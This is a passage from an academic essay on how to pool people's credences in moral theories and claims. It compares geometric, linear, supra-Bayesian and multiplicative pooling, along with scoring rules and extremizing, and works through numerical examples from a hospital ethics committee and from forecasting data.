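The geometric pool also depends on how finely the options are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew show this with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain, and their numbers can also serve as credences in moral theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person.

| | Total utilitarianism | Average utilitarianism | Duty-based theory |
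|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second respondent | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

Both respondents give the duty-based theory a credence of 0.5, but its pooled credence is 0.515. If the list had offered only "utilitarianism" and "duty-based theory", both respondents would have given each theory 0.5, and the pooled credences would have been the same. Because the two disagree about which version of utilitarianism is right, the geometric means of both versions are lower, while that of the duty-based theory stays at 0.5. Rescaling the three values to sum to 1 then raises them all by the same factor, which puts the duty-based theory above 0.5.

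The effect is small here because the respondents disagree only mildly. If one respondent instead gives the two versions 0.49 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.49, the geometric means are 0.07 each. The duty-based theory then gets 0.78, although both respondents give it 0.5.

Splitting a theory into several versions never raises its share of a geometric pool if each person's total credence in it stays the same. By Hölder's inequality, the geometric means of the parts add up to at most the geometric mean of the whole, and they are equal only if all respondents divide the theory in the same proportions. Families of theories that philosophers have developed into rival versions are therefore at a disadvantage against those listed as a single item. An organiser who wants to favour the duty-based theory can list six kinds of utilitarianism, or combine all duty-based theories into one.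 But people tend to spread credence evenly over a list, so listing six kinds of utilitarianism will probably also increase the total credence they give it. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

Averaging log-odds separately for each theory avoids having to choose a partition, but the results may not sum to 1. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three exclusive options. Each expert gives a different option 0.5 and the other two 0.25. Averaging log-odds one option at a time gives each option 0.325, for a total of 0.974. Rescaling restores the sum to 1, but it raises the credence in each option from 0.325 to 0.333 only because the other two were pooled as well.

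*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes a related dilemma. Suppose the respondents give credences in utilitarianism as well as in its two versions and the duty-based theory. Dividing by the sum of all four geometric means makes no sense, because the claims overlap and the sum counts utilitarianism twice. The group could pool only the credences in the two versions and the duty-based theory, then add the results for the two versions to get its credence in utilitarianism. But that credence would then depend on how many versions the list contains.

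Defenders of geometric pooling can say that disagreement within a family of theories is informative. A total utilitarian may object that average utilitarianism can count against creating a happy person who would be slightly less happy than the average. An average utilitarian may reply that total utilitarianism prefers an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one that flourishes. If both objections are sound, utilitarianism as a whole is less plausible, and a pool that records only "0.5 for utilitarianism" would hide this. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes a similar complaint about linear pooling with the case of Mr X, who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and their answers can show that he should ignore one of the professors.

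The complaint is fair, but geometric pooling is a crude way to use such information. It lowers the credence in utilitarianism whether the two people have refuted each other or merely have different tastes about something neither has studied. It would also only dilute the credences of a respondent whose views on the subdivisions are absurd. Mr X's remedy was to change the weights.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on tracing materials through an economy, the statistician Dennis Lindley and Genest and Zidek rejected such consistency tests on the grounds that a pooled distribution is no individual's belief and so need not behave like one. That is reasonable when the pool is only a summary, but less so when a hospital must justify a policy by its pooled credence in utilitarianism. The hospital would struggle to defend a figure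 that would have been higher with a shorter questionnaire.

A group could first pool its credences in the families and then its opinions about the versions within each family. In the example, this gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. But agreeing on the families is difficult. Rule utilitarianism, for instance, tells people to follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if everybody followed them, so it could be grouped with utilitarianism or with theories of duty.

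Geometric pooling has a corresponding advantage when respondents rule out an option. Roche considers it essential that the ratios between the remaining options stay the same. If both respondents rule out average utilitarianism and rescale their credences, the geometric pool gives total utilitarianism 0.32 and the duty-based theory 0.68, whether they drop the option before or after pooling. The linear pool gives total utilitarianism 0.325 if they drop it before pooling and 0.333 if they drop it after. Getting the same result in either order is a special case of external Bayesianity, which geometric pooling satisfies.

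### Scoring rules and pooling rules

Neyman and Roughgarden have linked each way of scoring forecasts to a way of pooling them. The quadratic rule penalises the squared distance between a forecaster's report and the truth. The logarithmic rule, which like the quadratic rule rewards honesty, scores a report of p by the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the truth. The score is ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false.

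A scoring rule gives a reported credence p one score if the claim is true and another if it is false. The first score minus the second is 2p − 1 under the quadratic rule and ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds, under the logarithmic rule. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) define a scoring rule's pool as the credence whose difference is the weighted average of the respondents' differences. Averaging 2p − 1 produces the linear pool, and averaging log-odds produces the geometric pool. Their definition also covers other scoring rules and more than two options.

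They also prove that the matching pool offers the largest guaranteed improvement over adopting a randomly chosen respondent's credence. For two equally weighted credences of 0.9 and 0.5, the linear pool is 0.70 and the geometric pool is 0.75. The table shows how much each pool improves on the average result of the random pick.

| Pooled credence | Logarithmic, claim true | Logarithmic, claim false | Quadratic, claim true | Quadratic, claim false |
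|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (linear) | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 (geometric) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The geometric pool guarantees a gain of 0.11 under the logarithmic rule, compared with only 0.04 for the linear pool. Under the quadratic rule, the linear pool guarantees a gain of 0.04, while the geometric pool may do worse than the random pick.

The matching pool's gain is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the group can be sure of it without learning the answer. The result therefore applies to moral claims, as long as they are true or false at all. But the group has no obvious reason to prefer one scoring rule over the other when nobody will ever be paid. Neyman and Roughgarden call the choice a value judgement about how different probabilities are. The logarithmic rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as far apart, and the quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same.

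For moral claims, whether differences or ratios between probabilities matter should depend on how the group will use the credence. If the group will maximise expected choiceworthiness, differences matter, because moving from 0.001 to 0.01 changes an option's expected choiceworthiness exactly as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.509. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear scale on these grounds. If the group will later update its credence by multiplying the odds, ratios matter, because a group that starts at 0.001 needs a likelihood ratio about ten times larger than if it had started at 0.01 to reach the same conclusion.

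The scoring result can also be read as an account of compromise. *Information from coincidences* (2026) restates a known theorem that the geometric pool is the unique distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence to the respondents' distributions. Here, the divergence is the loss in logarithmic score that someone who holds the pooled credences expects from using a respondent's credences instead. If two equally weighted respondents have credences of 0.9 and 0.5, the average expected loss is 0.112 for the geometric pool, 0.75, and 0.118 for the arithmetic mean, 0.70.

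But one can equally ask how much the respondents expect to lose, by their own credences, if the group adopts the pool. Their average expected loss is smaller for 0.70 than for 0.75, even though the score is still logarithmic. This agrees with Pettigrew's accuracy argument, which favours weighted averages whichever honest score the members share. So preferring the logarithmic score does not commit a group to geometric pooling. The group also needs a reason to calculate expected loss using the pooled credence, and a compromise that the members have to accept seems to call for using their own credences instead.

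*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that geometric pooling usually does better than linear pooling on real-world forecasts. This is evidence that forecasters who give extreme probabilities tend to have good grounds for them. Before relying on the result in ethics, one would need to know whether the same is true of people who are 99.9 per cent sure about insects. Neyman and Roughgarden's later paper gives a method for learning the weights of a geometric pool from experience, but it too requires a long series of outcomes and experts who are at least roughly calibrated.

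## Treating opinions as evidence about moral truth: supra-Bayesian pooling

Linear and geometric pooling average people's reported credences. Supra-Bayesian pooling instead uses an observer with her own prior credences, who updates on the reports by Bayes' rule, as she would on any other evidence. Her updated credences are the pooled result. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, note that the observer can be real or fictitious, and inside or outside the group.

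Suppose Hana takes over as chair of the hospital's ethics committee and has no view on claim B, that assisted dying on request is permissible, so her prior is 0.5. Before hearing from Clara, the palliative-care doctor, Hana thinks a doctor with Clara's experience would report a credence of 0.9 with probability 0.3 if B is correct and with probability 0.1 if it is not. Clara reports 0.9, so Hana's odds triple and her credence rises to 0.75.

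For any number of respondents and moral worlds, the rule is

P(world, given the profile) = P(profile, given the world) × P(world) / (sum of the same product over all the worlds).

The observer needs the probability of the whole profile, because one person's answer may make another's more likely. If ten people each choose one of eleven answers, there are about 26 billion possible profiles, and the observer needs a probability for each one in every moral world. Dietrich and List say it is unclear where such a detailed model could come from or how a group could agree on it, although they grant that a thorough Bayesian may regard the method as the rationally required one.

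Morris presented his 1974 theory as the first account of using experts that fully agrees with the subjectivist view of probability. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on it, proves that with one calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision-maker should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own prior and rescale. If Ana applies this rule to a yes-or-no claim that she and a calibrated friend each hold at 0.8, her odds rise from 4 to 16, which takes her to 0.94. But if the friend lent Ana the book that convinced her, she should stay near 0.8. The main objection to Morris's multiplicative rule in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* is that it does not let the decision-maker model this dependence between her own assessment and the expert's.

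### A model with correlated log-odds

A model with three parameters can handle dependence among the respondents. It assumes that if a claim is correct, each respondent's log-odds on it follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If the claim is incorrect, the mean is −m and the variance is the same. In both cases, any two respondents' log-odds have correlation r. Since r is the correlation that remains once the truth of the claim is fixed, it reflects shared upbringing, reading and mistakes.

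For a single respondent with log-odds x, the normal density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2v) if the claim is correct and to exp(−(x + m)²/2v) if it is not. The ratio of the first to the second is exp(2mx/v), so an observer with an even prior ends with log-odds of (2m/v)x. She can adopt the respondent's credence unchanged only if 2m = v, which is therefore the condition for calibration. If 2m is smaller than v, the respondent is overconfident, and the observer should shrink the log-odds towards 0.

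With n respondents, only their average log-odds matter. How far each person stands from the average has the same distribution whether or not the claim is correct, and it is independent of the average itself. The average has mean m or −m, and its variance is

(nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

Putting this in place of v in the formula for one respondent gives

posterior log-odds = (2m/v) × (n × average log-odds) / (1 + (n − 1)r).

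Suppose 100 people have average log-odds of 0.405, which corresponds to a credence of 0.6. The observer's credence depends on r and on how calibrated she thinks they are.

| Correlation r | Calibrated (2m = v) | Exaggerating twofold (2m = v/2) | No connection with the truth (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |

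For calibrated respondents with r = 0, the odds are 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The factor n/(1 + (n − 1)r) is the number of independent people the group is equivalent to. A hundred people with r = 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent people, and no survey with that correlation, however large, is equivalent to more than ten. With r = 0.5 the limit is two. So once a survey has a few hundred respondents, learning what they have in common is far more useful than recruiting more of them. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* uses a normal model for estimates of an uncertain quantity and likewise finds that the result is quite sensitive to dependence.

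If the observer's prior is not even, she adds its log-odds to the result. With calibrated respondents and r = 0.5, an observer who starts at Ana's 0.8 ends at 0.90, and one who starts at Ben's 0.2 ends at 0.36. They end on opposite sides of 0.5 even though they heard the same hundred people and accept the same model. A group that wants a single answer must therefore first agree on a prior and on the likelihoods. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, suspects that this could be a harder pooling problem than the original one.

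Even calibration depends on the observer. If Hana, who starts at 0.5, should move to 0.9 when Clara reports 0.9, Ben should move only to 0.69, and he will think Clara overconfident. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* argues that calibration has no useful definition apart from a particular decision-maker. The model also assumes that respondents answer sincerely. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, separates this Bayesian literature from a game-theoretic one, in which the better-informed party may have reasons to withhold what he knows. If respondents know that the canteen's menu depends on the pool, the observer also has to consider what they would gain by exaggerating.

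### What the observer must believe about morality

Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, explain that expert judgement is valuable in that field because hard data are so scarce. Ethics has no hard data, so nothing outside the model will correct a wrong value of m. If m is 0, the formula gives log-odds of 0 whatever people say, so Hana's credence would not change even if a million people were 99 per cent sure that torture is wrong. If m were negative, she ought to believe the opposite of what she hears. To learn from moral opinions, she therefore has to assume that moral claims can be correct and that people are more inclined to believe them when they are.

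She may be unsure of this. Suppose that after hearing the answers she still gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that moral opinions have no connection with the truth. Under that hypothesis her credence would stay at 0.5, so her overall credence can't exceed 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, even if everyone agrees. Doubt about whether people track moral truth therefore limits her confidence, however many people she asks.

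The two means need not be equally far from 0.5. Most people enjoy chicken, so Hana may expect them to resist claim A, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, even if it is correct. Suppose she expects an average credence of about 0.4 if A is correct and 0.2 if it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds around each figure. If the survey average is 0.4, the likelihood ratio is about 6.8, and her credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.87, which no average of the answers would produce. Her reasoning is sound if appetite really does distort moral judgement, but anyone who wants to reach 0.87 can claim a similar bias on the other side. An observer should at least write down her expectations before she sees the answers.

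*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* defines an expert as someone who "shares Your world-view", so that two people with identical information would hold identical opinions. It calls it rash to rely too naively on anyone whose world-view conflicts with one's own. This restriction is reasonable for engineers, but in ethics it would let Ana ignore Ben whenever she decides that his 0.2 comes from a different outlook rather than different information. Dietrich discusses the view, which he associates with John Harsanyi, that rational people differ only because they have had different information, including their earliest experiences. On that view, Ana can always learn something from Ben's 0.2. Dietrich himself believes that people with the same information can disagree, and this seems most likely on moral questions.

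### What counts as truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks, so they can use the model as it stands, but they must explain why m should be positive. Evolutionary critics argue that natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those attitudes were correct. A realist can answer that people also reason, and sometimes reach conclusions that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured, such as that we have duties to distant strangers. This suggests that m should be larger for opinions people have reached by reasoning than for those they have always held. The answer is less convincing because reasoning itself starts from the intuitions in question.

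Constructivists hold that a moral claim is correct if people would accept it at the end of a suitable procedure, for instance informed reflection under fair conditions. They can easily explain a positive m, since people's present opinions are a rough forecast of what they would think after reflection. Realists treat an upbringing that pushes everyone in the same direction as a shared source of error. Constructivists count only the part of its influence that would not survive reflection towards the correlation r, because they regard the rest as part of the truth. The realist may therefore put r at 0.5 and the constructivist at 0.1. If both regard the hundred respondents as calibrated, the realist arrives at 0.69 and the constructivist at 0.98. If the procedure starts from each person's own values, Ana and Ben may reach different conclusions after reflection, and the observer has to say whose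 truth she is estimating.

Expressivists, called non-cognitivists in earlier sections, have no independent truth to put into the likelihoods. Many of them would say that calling a moral claim true is only endorsing it. Hana could still ask what she would endorse after hearing everything relevant, and treat other people's opinions as forecasts of that. She would give a large m to people who have often persuaded her, and perhaps an m of 0 to a colleague whose reactions never resemble hers. This is coherent, but the result is a prediction about Hana, so another observer with the same prior and the same answers could reach a quite different figure without either of them making a mistake. Expressivists who want a credence for the group will probably do better to treat the pool as a compromise and average people's credences.

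### Estimating the model without an answer key

One proposal is to use the coherence checks described earlier. If someone's credences in a claim and in its denial, given some weeks apart, don't add up to 1, the gap is partly random noise, which researchers can measure. Suppose a respondent would be calibrated without noise, with m = 1 and v = 2, but noise with variance 2 raises the total variance to 4. Then 2m/v falls from 1 to 0.5, and the observer should halve her log-odds. The checks are useful for this, but they correct only for noise. The calculation still assumes a value for m, which the checks can't measure, because a respondent can be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything.

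Another proposal is to estimate m from agreement after reflection. Researchers would collect opinions, let people read and debate for some months, collect opinions again, and measure how well the first answers predicted the final consensus. For a constructivist, this comes close to measuring the right thing, but for a realist it shows only how well people predict their own later opinions. Groups can also converge for bad reasons, such as the pull of the majority in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Having several groups with different traditions reflect separately would be more informative. If they converged, pressure within a group could not explain it, but common human biases still could.

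Past moral change seems to come closer to providing known answers against which to check people's opinions. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, so one could compare that judgment with what people believed in 1700. The comparison is mostly informative about r. With m = 1 and v = 2, about a quarter of individuals are on the wrong side of a given question. The probability that the average of a hundred people is on the wrong side is less than one in a trillion if r = 0, about 1.6 per cent if r = 0.1, and about 16 per cent if r = 0.5. A society whose members mostly accepted slavery is therefore about ten times as probable if r = 0.5 as if r = 0.1. This is good evidence that moral errors are strongly correlated, and a reason to distrust the 0.98 in the table. One should discount this evidence somewhat, because people remember the cases in which the majority was wrong.

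The historical method gives a much weaker estimate of m. It scores past people against present opinion, so any mistake we share with them counts as a success. It also covers only questions that later generations reopened, so it misses errors that nobody has noticed.

More survey data will not solve the problem either. Suppose a hundred people answer a thousand claims, of which half are correct, and the same m, v and r hold for all of them. The variance of answers within a claim estimates v(1 − r), and the variance of the averages between claims estimates m² + v(1 + 99r)/100. These are 1 and 2.01 if m = 1, v = 2 and r = 0.5, but also if m = 0, v = 3 and r = 2/3. In the first case people are calibrated, and an average of 0.6 deserves a credence of 0.69. In the second their opinions are worthless as evidence. The distribution of the averages would have a slightly different shape in each case,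 but only someone certain that opinions are normally distributed could use that to tell the cases apart, and even they could not distinguish m = 1 from m = −1.

For these reasons, an observer should present supra-Bayesian results as a table of assumptions and outcomes, like the one above, rather than as a single credence. The method is still useful because it makes people state beliefs about reliability and dependence that the weights in an average leave vague.

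### Combining evidence instead of credences

Some of the trouble arises because a credence is a poor summary of the reasons behind it. Suppose Eva and Farid both start from even odds on claim B and both arrive at a credence of 0.9. The table gives four ways this could have happened. In it, "×3" means that an argument triples the odds, "÷3" means that it divides them by three, and the arguments are independent of one another.

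| Shared arguments | Eva's own | Farid's own | Combined odds | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×9 | none | none | 9 | 0.90 |
| ×3 | ×3 | ×3 | 27 | 0.96 |
| none | ×9 | ×9 | 81 | 0.99 |
| ×27 | ÷3 | ÷3 | 3 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the same argument impressed both respondents, and each has a reservation that the other has not thought of. Together they should be less confident than either is alone. The correlated log-odds model never produces this result for calibrated respondents and an even prior, because the lowest value it can give is the average.

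People often cannot spell out their evidence. Dietrich shows that they need not, provided that each reports two credences, a prior based only on what everyone knows and a posterior that includes private evidence. The ratio of a person's posterior to her prior in a moral world is proportional to the likelihood of her evidence in that world, so the evidence itself drops out of the calculation. The group's credence in each world is proportional to

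group's prior × (Ana's posterior / Ana's prior) × (Ben's posterior / Ben's prior),

and so on for further people. If everyone has the same prior, this is multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the respondents' probabilities, corrects for their shared starting point and rescales. The starting point matters enormously. In Dietrich's example, two people both hold 0.75. The group should hold 0.99 if they started from 0.1, 0.9 if they started from 0.5, and only 0.5 if they started from 0.9.

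Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether assisted dying is permissible. Ana has no private evidence, and her credence has been 0.8 throughout. Ben's was 0.5 until his father asked to die and later changed his mind, and it is now 0.2. Their priors differ only because they interpret the same public arguments differently, and Dietrich recommends pooling such priors geometrically. With equal weights, the group's prior odds are 2. Ben's experience divided his odds by 4, so the group's odds fall to 0.5 and its credence to 0.33. Averaging 0.8 and 0.2 would have given 0.5 and treated Ana's interpretation of the public arguments as if it were private evidence like Ben's.

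The formula requires people's private evidence to be independent once the moral world is fixed, though Dietrich also derives a more complex version for evidence that overlaps. The formula also requires people to remember or reconstruct a prior, which few could do for a moral belief they have held since childhood. The most questionable condition in ethics is that the group must accept each person's own judgement of how strong her evidence is. Dietrich's reason is that nobody else observed it, as when one juror notices a suspicious smile that the others would not have recognised. In ethics, though, Ana may know exactly what happened to Ben's father and still deny that it bears on whether assisted dying is permissible. The group would also have to accept a respondent's report that a religious vision multiplied her odds by a thousand.

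Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, ask people to share their evidence, count each item once and derive the credence from the total. They represent evidence as draws from an urn. Someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 3 in 10 both expect heads with probability 0.3, but the first opinion is much more resilient, and only the counts show this. In their main example, two people on a hiring committee assess a television developer. One knows of six successful shows and two failures, the other of two successes and six failures. With a uniform prior, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, their credences in the next show's success are 0.7 and 0.3. Both failures known to the first member are also known to the second. Together they have therefore seen eight successes and six distinct failures, and with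 the same prior the committee's credence is 9/16, or about 0.56.

The urn model suits some moral questions better than others. Babic and colleagues point out that if two people have each seen about 100 successes in 1,000 draws, their combined estimate stays near 10 per cent, whereas multiplying the odds would give about 1 per cent. Staying near 10 per cent is right when the estimate is of a frequency, such as the share of requests for assisted dying that a hospital ought to grant. But Claim B is either correct or not, so independent evidence about it should push the credence towards 0 or 1.

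When nobody knows how much the evidence overlaps, their method gives a range for the group's credence. The range is 0.82 to 0.95 for two equally resilient people at 0.9, and 0.44 to 0.56 for Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2. These limits also assume an urn, so they are too narrow for a claim like B, for which the table above gives values from 0.75 to 0.99. A committee can usually do better than either range by spending an afternoon listing its arguments and marking the shared ones. The members will still disagree about how strong each argument is, but they will stop counting the same one twice.

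## When to push the pooled credence beyond the average

A doctor works out the dose of a drug for his patient. He knows he sometimes makes mistakes, so his credence in the result is 0.97. He asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and she arrives at the same dose with a credence of 0.96. Any weighted average of the two credences lies between them, so averaging would make him slightly less confident because his colleague agreed with him. Christensen, who devised the example, thinks the doctor should become more confident. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues agree in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), and use "synergy" for cases where credences support one another and the result lies outside their original range.

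The doctors' agreement justifies a higher credence because two separate slips would hardly ever lead to the same wrong dose, but it does not remove doubts they share. Suppose each doctor's doubt includes a 0.02 credence that the hospital's dosage table contains a misprint. Their agreement makes a slip very unlikely, but a misprint would have misled them both, so their joint credence should rise only to about 0.98.

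### Multiplying separate evidence

For people who share a prior p, the last section's formula for private evidence reduces to multiplicative pooling, which gives each moral world a credence proportional to

P₁(world) × P₂(world) × … × Pₙ(world) / p(world)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each person's credence already includes the prior, so multiplying n credences counts the prior n times. To count it only once for a yes-or-no claim, the group multiplies everyone's odds and divides by the prior odds n − 1 times. For example, two people who each hold a credence of 0.8 have odds of 4. If they started from 0.5, where the odds are 1, the pooled odds are 16 and the pooled credence is about 0.94. If they started from 0.7, where the odds are about 2.33, the pooled odds are about 6.9 and the pooled credence is about 0.87. The second result is lower because each person needed less evidence to reach 0.8 from 0.7 than from 0.5,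 so there is less evidence to combine.

| Shared prior | Credences 0.8 and 0.8 | Credences 0.8 and 0.6 | Credences 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Someone who started at 0.7 and now holds 0.6 has found evidence against the claim, so the pool for 0.8 and 0.6 can fall below 0.8. The last column has Ana's and Ben's credences. The higher their shared prior, the more evidence against the claim Ben must have found to reach 0.2, and the lower the pool.

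Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling when people have different private information and share only some fixed background knowledge. They defend it with an axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the same result whether one person learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Averaging violates the axiom. If Ana and Ben both hold 0.5 and an experience doubles Ana's odds, their average rises to 0.58, but pooling first and then learning the same thing would give 0.67. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy the axiom. Their proof starts with a group whose members all spread their credences evenly over the worlds, then replaces each member's credences with those of a real respondent, one at a time. Each replacement can be treated as learning, because any credences could have come from an even spread and a suitable piece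 of evidence. By the axiom, each step therefore multiplies the pool by that respondent's credences.

The axiom does not determine the prior. If the respondents share no background knowledge, Dietrich and List find it plausible to start from an even prior, though they acknowledge that this raises well-known philosophical problems. One that is serious in ethics is that an even prior depends on how the options are divided. Suppose two people each give consequentialism 0.5, deontology 0.25 and virtue ethics 0.25. With an even prior over the three theories, the pooled credence in consequentialism is 0.67. If the questionnaire had combined the other two theories into one option, the even prior for consequentialism would have been 0.5, and so would the pooled credence. A group that wants to multiply credences therefore has to find out its members' actual priors.

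Easwaran and colleagues derive the product of the odds in another way. They imagine someone who thinks a peer is more likely to report a credence the closer it is to the truth. She thinks the peer is nine times as likely to report 0.9 if the claim is correct as if it is incorrect, and four times as likely to report 0.8. By Bayes' rule, she should then multiply her own odds by the peer's. They offer this as a heuristic for equally reliable people with independent evidence, and they modify it for peers who share background knowledge. Without that modification, a peer's 0.8 always counts in favour of the claim, even if the peer's credence was 0.9 last year.

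Multiplying credences in the claim itself can be wrong even when the evidence is separate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) both use the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts forecast the next toss, and each has seen one earlier toss land heads, so each holds 2/3. The group should hold 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones. But multiplying their odds gives 4, or a credence of 4/5. This is too high because the two earlier tosses are independent given the coin's chance of heads, but not given only the result of the next toss. The group has to multiply the experts' probabilities for each possible chance of heads, which gives 3/4. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) restates Dietrich's general result that, for opinions about objective chance, the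 multiplicative rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

In ethics, a principle can play the role of the coin's bias. Suppose Eva's and Farid's experiences are both evidence about how much a patient's autonomy matters, and therefore about claim B, that assisted dying on request is permissible. The committee should then combine their opinions about autonomy and work out its credence in B from the result, because multiplying their credences in B would usually push the pooled credence too far.

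### Extremizing an average

Few groups know where their members started or how much their evidence overlaps, so forecasters often use a shortcut called extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 2.5 turns a pooled credence of 0.6 into 0.73 and one of 0.8 into 0.97. A factor of 1 leaves the geometric pool unchanged, and a factor below 1 moves it towards 0.5. For n equally weighted people who started from 0.5, multiplicative pooling is the same as extremizing by a factor of n, since the sum of their log-odds is n times the average. If their evidence partly overlaps, the right factor is smaller. The right factor is about 1.6 in the coin example with separate tosses. In the correlated log-odds model of the last section, it can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation if the respondents are calibrated.

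The shortcut pushes the pool away from 0.5, which is wrong if people started somewhere else. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days. A forecast of 40 per cent there is more extreme than one of 30 per cent, although it is closer to 0.5, so they measure extremeness from the shared base rate. Suppose two people both began with a credence of 0.1 that killing insects for convenience is gravely wrong, and separate experiences brought each of them to 0.3. Doubling the average log-odds gives 0.16, whereas multiplicative pooling with the prior correction gives 0.62, so the two methods disagree about whether the claim is more likely correct than not. Weather records give the base rate for rain in Phoenix, but no such record exists for moral claims.

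### Why extremizing helps forecasters

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, tried to explain why pushing the average towards 0 or 1 had improved its accuracy in their own study of forecasts of international events. One explanation is random error, since someone whose real opinion is 0.99 can err upwards by only 0.01 but downwards by much more. If a person with a real credence of 0.9 reports 0.985 half the time and 0.55 the other half, the average report is only 0.77. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the average of log-odds, which converts back to 0.9 in this example.

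Extremizing also improved the median, so random error could not be the whole explanation. Baron and colleagues propose that forecasters deliberately hold back because they know they are missing information. Someone whose only two clues both point strongly towards an event may still say 0.6, since other clues may point the other way. If everyone holds back like this and they have different clues, the group as a whole knows more than its average suggests. If each forecaster multiplies her log-odds by a number c below 1, the group can undo this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1/c. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best factor for the pooled log-odds was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

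Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter version of this idea on over 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. This version had a lower quadratic penalty than the average, the median and some more elaborate rules. According to the essay *Aggregating forecasts*, the best factor lay between 1.161 and 3.921, and the real forecasts did not fit the model's statistical assumptions. The lower factor changes a pooled credence of 0.8 to 0.83, and the higher one changes it to 0.996. So the best factor was considerably uncertain even for questions that all had answers.

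Other results are more mixed. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and linear and geometric pooling did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5 and 95 per cent. In that range the two averages hardly differ, but extremizing by a factor of 2.5 would still change the result a great deal.

The table shows how several pools performed on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. Lower penalties are better.

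| Pool | Quadratic, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Quadratic, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric, factor 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

On Metaculus forecasts, extremizing made almost no difference to the quadratic penalty and made the logarithmic one worse, because the logarithmic penalty is very large for confident mistakes. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped much more. Extremizing probably failed to help partly because Metaculus users can see what the community thinks, so their forecasts already contain some of one another's information. Members of the public also hear one another's moral opinions all the time, so they are more like Metaculus users than isolated forecasters.

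Lichtendahl and colleagues found that when forecasters share information, their average should be extremized less, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. They tested a method that allows for this on several statistical and machine-learning models' predictions of loan defaults and defective used cars, and the results suggested that it may be more accurate than several leading methods. Models trained on the same data often rely on the same features, much as philosophers trained on the same books find the same arguments compelling. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that extremizing doesn't always help an average taken on a scale similar to log-odds. But if some forecasters know more than others, the average is more likely than not to need it.

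*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the extremizing factor is an extra parameter that an analyst can adjust. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor would have improved them, but that factor may not improve the next ones. A forecaster can at least test it on new questions.

### How much moral evidence is private

Random error surely affects moral answers too, but averaging the log-odds or taking the median deals with it, so it gives no reason for an additional factor. Baron and colleagues also assume that everybody is trying to reach the best estimate that all the available information supports, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. This doesn't fit Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 if the gap comes from different principles, because neither number is then a mistaken estimate of the other or of a value halfway between them.

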